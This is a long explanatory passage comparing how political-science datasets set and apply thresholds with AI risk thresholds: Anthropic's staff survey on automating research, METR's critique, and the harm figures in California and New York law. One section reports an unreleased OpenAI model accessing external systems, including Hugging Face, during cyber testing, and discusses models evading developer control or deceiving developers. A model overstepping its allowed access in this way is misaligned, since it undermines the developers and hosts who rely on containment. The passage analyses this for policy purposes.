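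Under a strict reading of the codebook, the three-year limit also means that a country that lost one point a year could go from +10 to -10 in two decades without ever having an adverse regime change. Between November 2016 and November 2020, the Center lowered the US score from 10 to 5 in four steps. The drop was one point too small for an adverse regime change and, at just under four years, also too slow. *USA Downgraded from Democracy to Anocracy* quotes a notice in which the Center nevertheless warned that further decline would trigger one. One more point would have made six, but only if the Center counted from 2016.

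### Cases near the line

Marshall and colleagues concede in the codebook that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. They chose six points because a change of that size tends to go with a real difference in how openly people can compete for power. Because they regard Polity scores as accurate only to within two points, reviewers decide individually on every case within two points of the cut-off, which should mean falls of four to eight points. About 15 percent of the cases they examine are in this range.

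The codebook has no criteria for these decisions. Its variable for the size of a fall starts at five points, which shows that reviewers can admit cases below the six-point threshold.

The two-point margin fits the results of a reliability check the Polity team did in 2000. The team compared countries' 1999 scores with the scores separate coders had given them for earlier years, leaving out countries whose regimes had changed in 1999. Of the 148 countries, 74 had identical scores, 45 differed by one point and 12 differed by two. The other 17, or about 11 percent, differed by more than two points, although the team found no evidence of a substantive regime change in any of them.

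A further difficulty, which neither the codebook nor the manual discusses, is that a fall is the difference between two scores, and either score may be wrong. If each is off by up to two points, a recorded fall of six could be a real fall of anywhere from two to ten. A real fall of five could be recorded as nine, which is outside the review band and would count automatically. The errors probably cancel to some extent, because coders check each new score against the previous ones.

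The codebook requires individual review of a country whose Polity score fell by five points. It has no such rule for borderline wars, such as a conflict with 950 deaths, though death tolls are probably less certain than Polity scores.

The band also differs from the buffer Karnofsky proposed for AI models, because a developer always acts inside that buffer. The Task Force's reviewers can decide either way, so their method relies more on judgement and less on caution. That is reasonable for a historical dataset, where wrongly including a country is about as bad as wrongly leaving one out, but it is harder to justify for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

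### When there is no score to fall

Roughly 45 of the 136 adverse regime changes involve a complete or nearly complete collapse of central authority. Coders cannot rely on the Polity score to find these cases, because the score depends on how a country chooses its chief executive, and a country without a functioning government has no settled way of doing so.

For such periods, Polity's coders replace the score with one of three special codes:

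| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| -66 | Interruption, usually by foreign occupation | A country that an enemy occupies during a war |
| -77 | Interregnum, a complete collapse of central authority | Lebanon, 1978 to 1986 |
| -88 | Transition between regimes | Cuba, 1959 and 1960 |

At times during Lebanon's interregnum, the government controlled only a few square blocks of Beirut. The Task Force counts any interregnum as an adverse regime change, whatever the scores before and after it. This rule also covers revolutions that replaced one autocracy with another, as in Cambodia in 1975 and Iran in 1979, where the score might change little or not at all. But coders usually treat an interregnum that lasts less than a year and leads to a new regime as part of the transition, so some short collapses don't appear in the data.

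When a country breaks up, the Task Force counts a state failure if the country's leaders resisted. It does not count one if they dissolved the state by legal means, as presumably happened in Czechoslovakia, because central authority did not collapse.

Finally, a state has failed if its government cannot effectively govern at least half the country, meaning that it cannot provide essential services and maintain reasonable security there. Coders are supposed to measure this "in terms of population and territory", but the codebook does not specify whether a government has to fail on both measures or only on one. A government that holds the coastal cities, with 70 percent of the people but only 30 percent of the land, could therefore be coded either way.

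The Polity manual has a simpler test, based on territory alone. Lambach and colleagues complained that Polity gives coders too little guidance on when to use -77, but Marshall and colleagues state in the 2013 manual, under a separate variable for divided countries, that a government without effective authority over at least half its territory is necessarily in a condition of state failure. The government with the coastal cities would fail this test, while Colombia's would have passed it in 2000.

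### How a collapsed state came to score zero

The special codes cause problems for statisticians. A researcher studying whether democracy promotes economic growth needs a score for every year, and treating -77 as an ordinary score would make Lebanon look many times more autocratic than any dictatorship. In 2002 the Polity team therefore added a second version of the scale, POLITY2, which removes the codes.

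It treats years of foreign interruption as missing data and spreads the change in score evenly over a transition. If a country scores -7 in 1957 and +5 in 1961, the three transition years between them become -4, -1 and +2. An interregnum becomes 0, which the manual describes as a "neutral" score. If a transition follows the interregnum, its scores also start from 0.

Zero is the midpoint of the scale, and many countries with working governments score close to it. The Polity team calls regimes in the middle "anocracies", meaning they mix democratic and autocratic features. In POLITY2, Lebanon in 1980 has the same score as the United States since January 2025, although the US government can collect taxes and enforce its laws throughout the country.

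The conversion also shows political changes that never happened. When a dictatorship with a score of -7 collapses, its score rises to 0 and it appears much more democratic, while the score of a collapsing democracy might fall from +7 to 0. Anyone who applied the six-point rule to POLITY2 alone would find that the democracy had failed and the dictatorship had improved. The Task Force avoids this mistake by using the -77 code itself to identify collapses.

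Plümper and Neumayer (2010), in *The Level of Democracy during Interregnum Periods*, call POLITY2 the most popular measure of a country's political regime. They argue that its scores for interregnums and the transitions they affect lack face validity, meaning that the scores don't look like plausible measurements of democracy even on simple inspection. As alternatives, they use imputation, which estimates missing values from the available data. Multiple imputation produces several estimates for each missing value, so that the final results reflect their uncertainty.

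Plümper and Neumayer recommend that researchers who use POLITY2 repeat their analysis with the alternatives and with multiple imputation. If the results change, the researchers should give a theoretical reason for the version they prefer. A software package, *felixhaass/recodepolity*, now makes these corrections. It also adjusts parts of the Polity score that partly reflect violent conflict, because that overlap is a problem for anyone who uses the score to explain civil wars.

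Better estimates help fill gaps in a long series, but they do not make the score meaningful for a country without a government. The original code recorded that coders could not rate the regime, and POLITY2 replaced it with a number that looks like a rating. An AI developer would make a comparable mistake if it recorded a model's risk as medium because its tests were inconclusive. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a dangerous ability made a more defensible choice, since they treated an inconclusive result as a reason for caution.

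## Why coders disagree, and how disagreement is measured

Two coders using the same codebook can code the same country differently for several reasons, and each reason requires a different remedy.

Coders may disagree because a rule is unclear. The Task Force's codebook, for example, has two incompatible rules for when a conflict ends, so two careful coders could follow different rules and reach different answers. A clearer rule would prevent this kind of disagreement.

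Coders may disagree because the evidence is thin. Sambanis (2004), in *What Is Civil War?*, looked for records of the "shifta" war, a rebellion in Kenya in the 1960s. Some researchers count a conflict as a civil war only if the stronger side, usually the government, loses at least 100 people. Sambanis found reports of dozens of dead police and soldiers but no clear evidence of 100, although the fighting seemed heavy enough to have killed that many. Only more historical research could settle this case, and the records may no longer exist.

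Coders may also use different cut-offs between answers. The V-Dem project asks experts how far each government respects its citizens' freedom from political killings, and two of the possible answers are "somewhat" and "mostly". Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) write in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that Mary's "somewhat" may be Bob's "mostly". Mary and Bob could know the same facts and understand the question the same way but still answer differently.

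Finally, coders may share a bias. If they all read the same alarming news, or all work for the company whose product they are judging, they may all make the same mistake. Comparing their answers would not reveal it, because the answers would agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of cases on which two coders agree. Suppose that they classify 100 country-years:

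| | Coder B: failure | Coder B: no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: failure | 5 | 5 |
| Coder A: no failure | 5 | 85 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 cases. But because failures are rare, a third coder who marked every case "no failure" without reading anything would also agree with either of them 90 percent of the time.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

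κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share we would expect if each coder recorded the same number of failures but assigned them to cases at random. In the example, each coder records a failure in 10 percent of cases. By chance, both would record a failure in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of cases, and both would record no failure in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. So p<sub>e</sub> is 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

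A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The lazy coder gets 0. For someone who wants a list of failures, 0.44 is a better guide than 90 percent to how useful the coders' work would be. At least one coder recorded a failure in 15 country-years, but both did in only five of those.

Kappa depends heavily on how common failure is. If the coders had agreed on 45 failures and 45 non-failures and split on the same 10 cases, their raw agreement would still be 90 percent, but kappa would be 0.80. This makes it hard to compare kappa between studies where failure is rare and studies where it is common. And if both coders find no failures, p<sub>e</sub> is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The same would happen if two evaluators judged every AI model to be below a threshold. Their complete agreement wouldn't show whether they would still agree about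 a model near the threshold.

### A dozen lists of civil wars

By 2004 about a dozen research projects had compiled lists of civil wars. Sambanis compared the lists for the years 1960 to 1993. The shortest of the major lists included 58 wars that started in that period, and the longest included 116. Many wars were on only one list.

Sambanis measured agreement with correlations, which for yes-or-no data are similar to kappa. In the example above, both are 0.44. The unit was the country-year, so two lists agreed on the start of a war only if they placed it in the same year. On one way of counting, the correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.96. The highest was between two editions of Correlates of War, the list most of the other projects relied on. The lowest was between the earlier of those editions and a list by Gleditsch and colleagues.

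This pair agreed better, at 0.62, on whether a country was at war in a given year. The lists in general also agreed better on this. Researchers disagreed less about whether a war had happened than about when it began and ended. For example, Correlates of War listed two civil wars in Cambodia, starting in 1970 and 1979, while later versions of the Gleditsch list had four, starting in 1967, 1970, 1978 and 1989.

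Some of the disagreement came from unclear rules. Many researchers believed that Correlates of War required 1,000 deaths in every year of a war. Sambanis read its publications and concluded that it had dropped this requirement in favour of a total for the whole war. In March 2004, as Sambanis was finishing the article, one of the project's researchers wrote to say that the project had never dropped it, and that poor editing of an earlier paper had given the wrong impression. Several members of the project had already read drafts of the article without correcting the error.

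Thin evidence made coders disagree more. In Argentina's "dirty war" of the 1970s, official military figures put the deaths from "terrorist attacks" at 492 between 1969 and 1980. The military regime killed an estimated 9,000 to 30,000 people between 1976 and 1983. It is hard to establish how many people died between 1973 and 1977. One list records a civil war in those years, another records one in 1975 and possibly the next two years, and a third records none. A separate list of mass killings records a politicide from 1976 to 1980.

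The correlations depend on more than how reliable the coders were. The projects used different definitions, and one required only 200 deaths, which would reduce agreement even among perfect coders. But most projects did little historical research of their own and took many of their cases from Correlates of War. They agreed partly because they copied from the same source, and they may have copied its mistakes too.

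Sambanis then tested whether the choice of list changes what researchers conclude about the causes of civil war. He ran the same statistical model on 12 versions of the data and kept all other information about each country the same.

| Factor | Link with the start of a civil war |
|---|---|
| Income per person | Wars less likely in richer countries, on every list |
| Population | Wars more likely in larger countries, on nearly every list |
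| Political instability | Wars more likely in unstable countries, but the link is too weak to be conclusive on some lists |
| Ethnic diversity | From no effect to a strong one, depending on the list |
| Economic growth | Inconclusive on every list, and positive on some but negative on others |

Findings about income and population are fairly robust to disagreement over when a war began, partly because both change slowly. If a coder dates a war two years late, the country's income in the year before the supposed start is still about right. But fighting can wreck economic growth within months, so a late date can make the damage from a war look like one of its causes.

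Even the finding about population may partly reflect the coding rules. A large country can reach 1,000 deaths more easily than a small one, and in one set of tests, the effect of population disappeared on the list that required only 200 deaths.

The results on how long wars last were even less stable. Sambanis compared four lists covering 1945 to 1999. On one list, wars were less likely to continue in richer countries, and on another they were more likely to. The other two showed no clear effect. A government asking whether economic aid shortens wars could have got any of these answers, depending on which list its advisers used.

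The problem persisted as the data improved. In a later article, Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis repeated several published studies with a new list of civil wars from 1945 to 2016, and reported that the original results were "often overturned or weakened".

### Estimating each coder's cut-offs

Sambanis could only compare finished lists. V-Dem collects individual ratings from experts working independently, usually about five for each country and year, and then fits a statistical model to estimate how each expert uses the scale.

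For freedom from political killings, the scale runs from 0, where the state kills opponents systematically, to 4, where there are no such killings. A 2 ("somewhat respected") means occasional killings, and a 3 ("mostly respected") means a few isolated cases. The model assumes that behind these categories is a continuous scale that nobody can observe directly, on which each country has a true position, z. An expert perceives that position with some error and then chooses a category according to private cut-offs. The probability that expert r chooses category k is:

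P(k) = F((τ<sub>r,k</sub> − z) / σ<sub>r</sub>) − F((τ<sub>r,k−1</sub> − z) / σ<sub>r</sub>)

The two values of τ are the expert's upper and lower cut-offs for the category, and σ<sub>r</sub> is the typical size of the expert's errors. F gives the probability that an error falls below a given value, usually on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve.

Suppose a country's true position is 0.5. Mary answers "somewhat" when she perceives a position between 0 and 1, while Bob answers "mostly" for the same range. Both have a typical error of 0.5. The probability that Mary answers "somewhat" is F(1) − F(−1), or about 68 percent, and Bob has the same probability of answering "mostly". They perceive the country equally well but usually give different answers. If Bob's typical error were 2, the probability that he answered "mostly" would fall to about 20 percent, and his rating would reveal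 little about the country.

V-Dem has only the experts' ratings, so it uses them to estimate the countries' positions, the experts' cut-offs and the size of their errors together. If one expert, Bob, is usually one category above his colleagues but his ratings rise and fall with theirs, the best explanation is that he has lower cut-offs, and V-Dem can adjust for that and still use his ratings. If his ratings rise and fall at random, the model treats them as unreliable and gives them less weight. Many other projects use a simple average, which doesn't adjust for cut-offs or reliability.

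Researchers can tell whether some experts are stricter than others only if the experts have rated some of the same cases. Most V-Dem experts rate a single country, so if the experts on Norway were stricter than those on Bolivia, nobody could tell from the two countries' ratings alone. V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country. Since 2016 it has also asked experts to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries with no names or dates.

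Experts all have the same information about a vignette and need no special knowledge to rate it. If two experts consistently rate vignettes differently, they probably draw the lines between categories in different places. V-Dem writes each vignette to fall near the boundary between two categories, because an easy case would reveal little about where an expert draws the line. It replaces vignettes that experts rank in different orders.

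Like kappa, V-Dem's method also has to discount agreement on easy cases. Several northern European countries have had very high, unchanging ratings since the Second World War. If V-Dem counted each year separately, the experts would seem extraordinarily reliable because they had agreed dozens of times on what is really one judgment. V-Dem therefore treats any period in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation.

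### When every coder becomes stricter

The model can correct for differences between experts, but not for a change that they all share. Suppose that in one year every expert becomes stricter and raises every cut-off by d. In the formula, τ − z becomes τ + d − z, or τ − (z − d), so the ratings are the same as if the experts had not changed and the country had become worse by d. Because V-Dem assumes that an expert's cut-offs stay the same over time, it would report that democracy had declined, even though the experts might still agree with one another as closely as before.

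Little and Meng (2024) argue in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that something like this may have happened. V-Dem's 2023 annual report had announced that the level of democracy for the average person in the world had fallen back to its 1986 level. Little and Meng looked for the same decline in indicators that require little judgment, and mostly did not find it. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s. Winners' shares of the vote had, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders tried to evade term limits in 60 of the 234 cases where they had reached them, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail had risen, but the number murdered for their work had been falling since about 2008.

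Little and Meng suggest that the press had been reporting more on threats to democracy, and that this made experts more pessimistic about the countries they rated. Another possible explanation is that leaders now undermine democracy in subtler ways that election results do not capture. Little and Meng cannot rule this out but think coder bias probably explains at least part of the gap.

V-Dem's headline results are not quite comparable with Little and Meng's main results, because V-Dem weighted countries by population and Little and Meng mostly did not. When Little and Meng did weight by population, their index also fell from about 2018, although the fall depended heavily on India and China.

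V-Dem's researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024). They objected that Little and Meng's index was a poor measure of democracy. Its correlation with V-Dem's index is only 0.16 among countries that V-Dem rates as more democratic. They argued that elected leaders now tend to weaken courts, the press and civil society gradually, and that no objective indicator captures this well. They also pointed out that V-Dem's experts rate specific things, such as election violence, on scales with written definitions. General pessimism about democracy would lower a country's overall score only if it affected most experts on many separate questions.

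But they conceded the central technical point, that the model would probably be unable to correct the ratings if all the experts on a country became stricter together for the same few years. They had looked for signs of this in other ways and found none. Since 2020, V-Dem has also asked newly recruited experts to rate selected dates back to 1900, so that they see recent events in a longer context.

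*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that V-Dem's researchers ran in 2024 with 334 of their experts. Of these experts, 88 percent thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country, but bad news at home could have made them more pessimistic about the world.

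To test the direction of influence, the researchers asked roughly half the experts about global democracy first and their own country second, and asked the rest in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), those asked about the world first rated the trend in their own country at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.35 for the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For comparison, the researchers also asked about local restaurants. Experts asked about global democracy first were significantly gloomier about those, at 0.63 compared with 0.71.

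This is evidence against a strong version of Little and Meng's theory, but it isn't conclusive. Only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part, and one extra question is a much weaker influence than ten years of worrying headlines. The experts had also finished their V-Dem ratings before the survey, so the experiment could not show whether gloom affects those ratings.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, another attempt to estimate democracy from observable facts, finds no change or at most a modest decline in the average level. Little and Meng (2024) point out in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that both sides in the original dispute accept that democracy is declining in some countries. The two sides disagree about the global trend, and recruiting more experts would not resolve that disagreement if the new experts read the same news.

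### Sixteen employees and one model

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate AI research. The threshold in its policy was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests for this that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule it out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

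One survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven people chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the five who gave other answers and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

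In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

One of METR's more serious objections was to the survey's lowest option, "unlikely". All 16 employees would have ticked it if they had all thought there was a 1 percent chance that the model could replace a researcher, and also if they had all thought the chance was 45 percent. A company would presumably want to respond very differently to these two unanimous results. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in any percentage.

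METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, a question it had studied in randomised trials with programmers. It was especially sceptical that staff who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it might achieve with better tools. Anthropic's documentation of Opus 4.6, quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), gives other estimates from the time of how much the model raised productivity, ranging from 30 to 700 percent with a median of 100 percent. Some of that variation could be real, because a model may help one person far more than another.

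The framing of the survey was a smaller concern. Its title named the safety level at stake, and its opening line told staff that Anthropic would use it as a main input in ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could lead people to understate what the model could do.

METR classed the follow-up as a minor issue too. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries Anthropic gave it. But contacting only those five can bias the result even if nobody feels pressure. Suppose four of the 16 had misread the question, and as a result two had overstated the model's abilities and two had understated them. The company would correct the overstatements but miss the understatements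 if it questioned only the people with worrying answers.

In the follow-up, one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR considered this a significant error. It wrote that an accurate summary would be that one participant did not directly answer, and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up. METR prepared a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

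All four problems that affect coders of state failure could have affected this survey, although METR does not make the comparison. According to Anthropic, some of the five had a different threshold in mind, which suggests that the rule was unclear. Some respondents may have had little experience with the model. Respondents may also have had different ideas of what a replacement for a junior researcher would have to do. All 16 worked for the company that would have had to take costly precautions if the answer had been yes.

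Reliability statistics would not have helped much, because kappa needs many cases and the survey had one. Anthropic could borrow V-Dem's idea of vignettes and ask staff to rate several older models, or written descriptions of imaginary ones, alongside the new model. Someone who thought that even a much weaker model could replace a researcher would evidently have a low cut-off, and Anthropic could take that into account without asking anyone to reconsider. The vignettes would not reveal a bias that the whole staff shared, so the company would need outside evidence to find one.

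METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mostly for reasons that were not in Anthropic's report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had been using it for months without any credible reports that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review, but METR says the company removed nothing.

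METR also thought Anthropic had set the threshold in the wrong place, because AI could advance dramatically faster before models had fully automated research. This could happen if models did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment, and people only chose the direction of research. Later in 2026, the pace of research at Anthropic was also disputed.

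## Thresholds set by deaths and economic damage

Anthropic's 16 employees judged what a model could do. Companies and legislators care about such abilities because of the harm that might follow, but they differ widely on how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

### The figures in laws and company policies

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

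- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Both parts of the definition have to be met, so 60 deaths caused by a model's faulty medical advice would probably not qualify. The definition is easy to misread. *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the law, lists the casualty figures and the three kinds of behaviour as four alternatives, which would make the definition much broader.

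Under the act, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A disaster involving only a model trained with fewer could not meet the definition, however many people died.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures as California's law and nearly the same wording, because the legislature amended it to bring the two closer. It does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

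OpenAI has two definitions of "severe harm". Its *Preparedness Framework* sets the level at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the new laws, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI left serious injuries out of this figure, so an attack that killed 10 people and badly injured 60 would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

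The second document is also OpenAI's public summary of how it follows the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The part of the EU AI Act that Koessler and colleagues quote requires such measures to be proportionate to a risk's severity and probability, but gives no number. OpenAI uses California's figures in this summary for European readers.

Anthropic has dropped the general figures that were in its first policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with examples such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. The company covers California's definition in separate documents. Google DeepMind (2025) refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without giving a figure.

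| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI, for legal compliance | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No general figure; Covid-19 is the yardstick for one threshold | No figure |
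| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe scale" | "Severe scale" |

OpenAI's two definitions differ by a factor of about 100. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to events at least as bad as Covid-19, which caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths. That is more than 100,000 times the threshold of 50 people in California's SB 53.

The definitions also imply different trade-offs between lives and money. California's figures equate one casualty with $20 million in damage. OpenAI's higher figures, if we take them as 1,000 people and $100 billion, equate one casualty with $100 million. Like the weights in an index of state failure, these ratios determine whether a deadly attack or an expensive one ranks as worse.

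Some of the gap in scale is reasonable. California's figures mostly determine what a developer must publish and report, which is a much lighter burden than withholding a model. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address lesser harms. But a reader who knows only one of OpenAI's documents could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 about what the company means by "severe harm".

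### What counts towards the total

Applying any of these figures requires counting the dead and adding up the damage. The State Failure Task Force's coders had to count deaths to apply their rule that a war must kill at least 1,000 people. The AI definitions leave open many of the questions that people who count war deaths have to answer, though none of the AI sources makes this comparison.

Suppose a gang uses a model to carry out 400 ransomware attacks in a month, each costing the victim $5 million. The total is $2 billion, but no single attack comes close to $1 billion. In California, this is a catastrophe only if the 400 attacks count as a "single incident", a term that neither state defines. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and a campaign by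 one gang would easily have fit. The legislature dropped the last two terms, so a court might well conclude that campaigns don't count. The draft also required more than 100 casualties, so the final version is broader in that respect. The Task Force, by contrast, has a written rule for merging events.

Indirect deaths are harder to count. The Task Force includes only direct deaths from a conflict. If a model shut down a city's power grid in winter, fifteen people might die in accidents that night, and others might die over the next month from cold or because their dialysis clinic had closed. The later deaths would probably count under SB 53, which only requires that a model "materially contribute" to deaths arising from the incident.

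But nobody could list those later victims by name. Statisticians would have to compare the month's deaths with the number they would normally expect, and such estimates vary a lot. If they put the indirect deaths at between 35 and 65, which is proportionally the same spread as in estimates of Covid-19 deaths, the total would be between 50 and 80, and the low end is one death short of California's threshold.

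Disasters with several causes raise a different problem. Anthropic's first policy counted only harm that would not have happened without the model. Suppose a terrorist gets the same dangerous advice from two chatbots, either of which would have been enough. Removing just one chatbot would not have prevented the attack, so under Anthropic's old test neither company's model caused it. Under a "materially contribute" standard, both models probably contributed, and the same deaths would count against both companies. New York's act originally required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, which the Future of Privacy Forum considered a narrower standard than California's.

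Both states exclude information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as the one behind a chatbot), so a developer can cite a textbook in its defense but not a rival's chatbot. Both also exclude lawful activity by the federal government. In New York, a developer may argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so the cause could remain in dispute long after the event.

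Finally, a fixed number is harder for a small population to reach, as Sambanis's comparison of civil war lists suggested. A threshold of fifty is low enough to cover a disaster in most towns, but OpenAI's "thousands" is not. An attack that killed 900 of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 inhabitants, almost a tenth of the nation, would not reach OpenAI's threshold.

A threshold set as a share of the population would cover Tuvalu, but it would treat 900 deaths in India as negligible. Another option is to keep the general figure and add a stricter one for particular groups. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

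### The Hugging Face breach

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was tightening security across its research systems because an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began work on another version of its *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the breached company as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

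The model's conduct might count as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or an escape from its developer's control, the second and third kinds of behaviour in SB 53. But there is no sign that anyone died or that the damage came near $1 billion, so the incident was not catastrophic by any harm figure in the table above.

OpenAI may not have had to report the breach to the state. California requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them involve harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. Whether the breach qualified would depend on whether the model deceived OpenAI and on what the test was for.

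OpenAI paused a major training run over an event that may not have met any legal definition of a serious incident. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, the company placed a new model, Astra, at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity because of what the model could do, without waiting for severe harm.

### Moving the threshold forward in time

A developer who wants to prevent a disaster cannot wait for the final death toll, as a historian can. If a company added safeguards only after 51 people had died, it might prevent the next attack but not the one that killed them. If it had already published the model's weights, it might not be able to prevent the next attack either.

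SB 53 partly avoids this problem because it defines catastrophic *risk*, so developers must consider disasters that have not happened. But the act sets a numerical threshold only for the harm. The probability must be "material", and it is unclear whether a one-in-10,000 chance of 51 deaths would qualify.

Expected harm combines the two. For one kind of attack over one year, Anterola and colleagues calculate it as:

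E[H] = N × P × h

Expected harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that each succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to shut down hospitals, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $500 million a year. If a new model would raise the success rate to 3 percent, expected harm would rise to $1.5 billion a year, with the extra $1 billion attributable to the model. The developer can calculate this before releasing the model.

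Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm with and without AI for each kind of attack and add up the differences. They define harm with AI separately for each way of releasing a model, because criminals have fewer chances to misuse a model restricted to vetted customers than one that anyone can download.

Expected harm does not distinguish between a few large disasters and many small ones. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people comes to 100 expected deaths a year, the same as 100 attacks a year that each kill one person. Only the first could cause more than 50 deaths in a single incident, so expected harm alone cannot show whether a model poses a catastrophic risk under California's law.

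### Why risk thresholds should not yet decide

Other industries already set limits on the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues note that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

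They argue that AI developers should define similar limits. If a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, it cannot so easily persuade itself later that the risk from a finished model is tolerable. It can also spend its safety budget consistently, because it can compare a cyber risk with a biological one. And it does not have to commit too early to particular safety measures, which may turn out to be wrong.

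The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. A general-purpose model can cause harm in many ways, and its benefits must be considered too. A company that must stay below a limit also has an incentive to produce low estimates. Even with perfect estimates, someone would have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing a risk, and how cautious to be when the evidence is uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

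They propose using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk. It would then model how an ability leads to harm and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would become too high. The same analysis shows what safeguards would bring the risk back down. From then on, the company mostly has to test what its AI models can do, which is easier than estimating the probability of a disaster each time.

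Even then, companies would treat the estimate as one consideration among several when setting the capability threshold. They could also consult risk estimates directly when deciding whether to release a model, but should not follow them mechanically. If the estimates become more reliable, companies could give them more weight.

This does not remove the errors in a risk estimate. If the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the company will set its capability threshold too high, and every later test will use the wrong threshold. The advantage is mostly that the company makes the difficult judgement before it has a particular product to delay, and outsiders have time to criticise that judgement.

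### An estimate of $67.9 billion

A calculation published by Anterola and colleagues in July 2026 shows that such estimates still need much improvement. Their central estimate was that cybercriminals would do an extra $67.9 billion of damage in a year if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were available to the public. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations.

They divided cybercrime into ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they started with the number of attempts per year without AI and assumed that the model would add a certain percentage. They then multiplied the extra attempts by their chance of success and the average damage. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, the calculation was:

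50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

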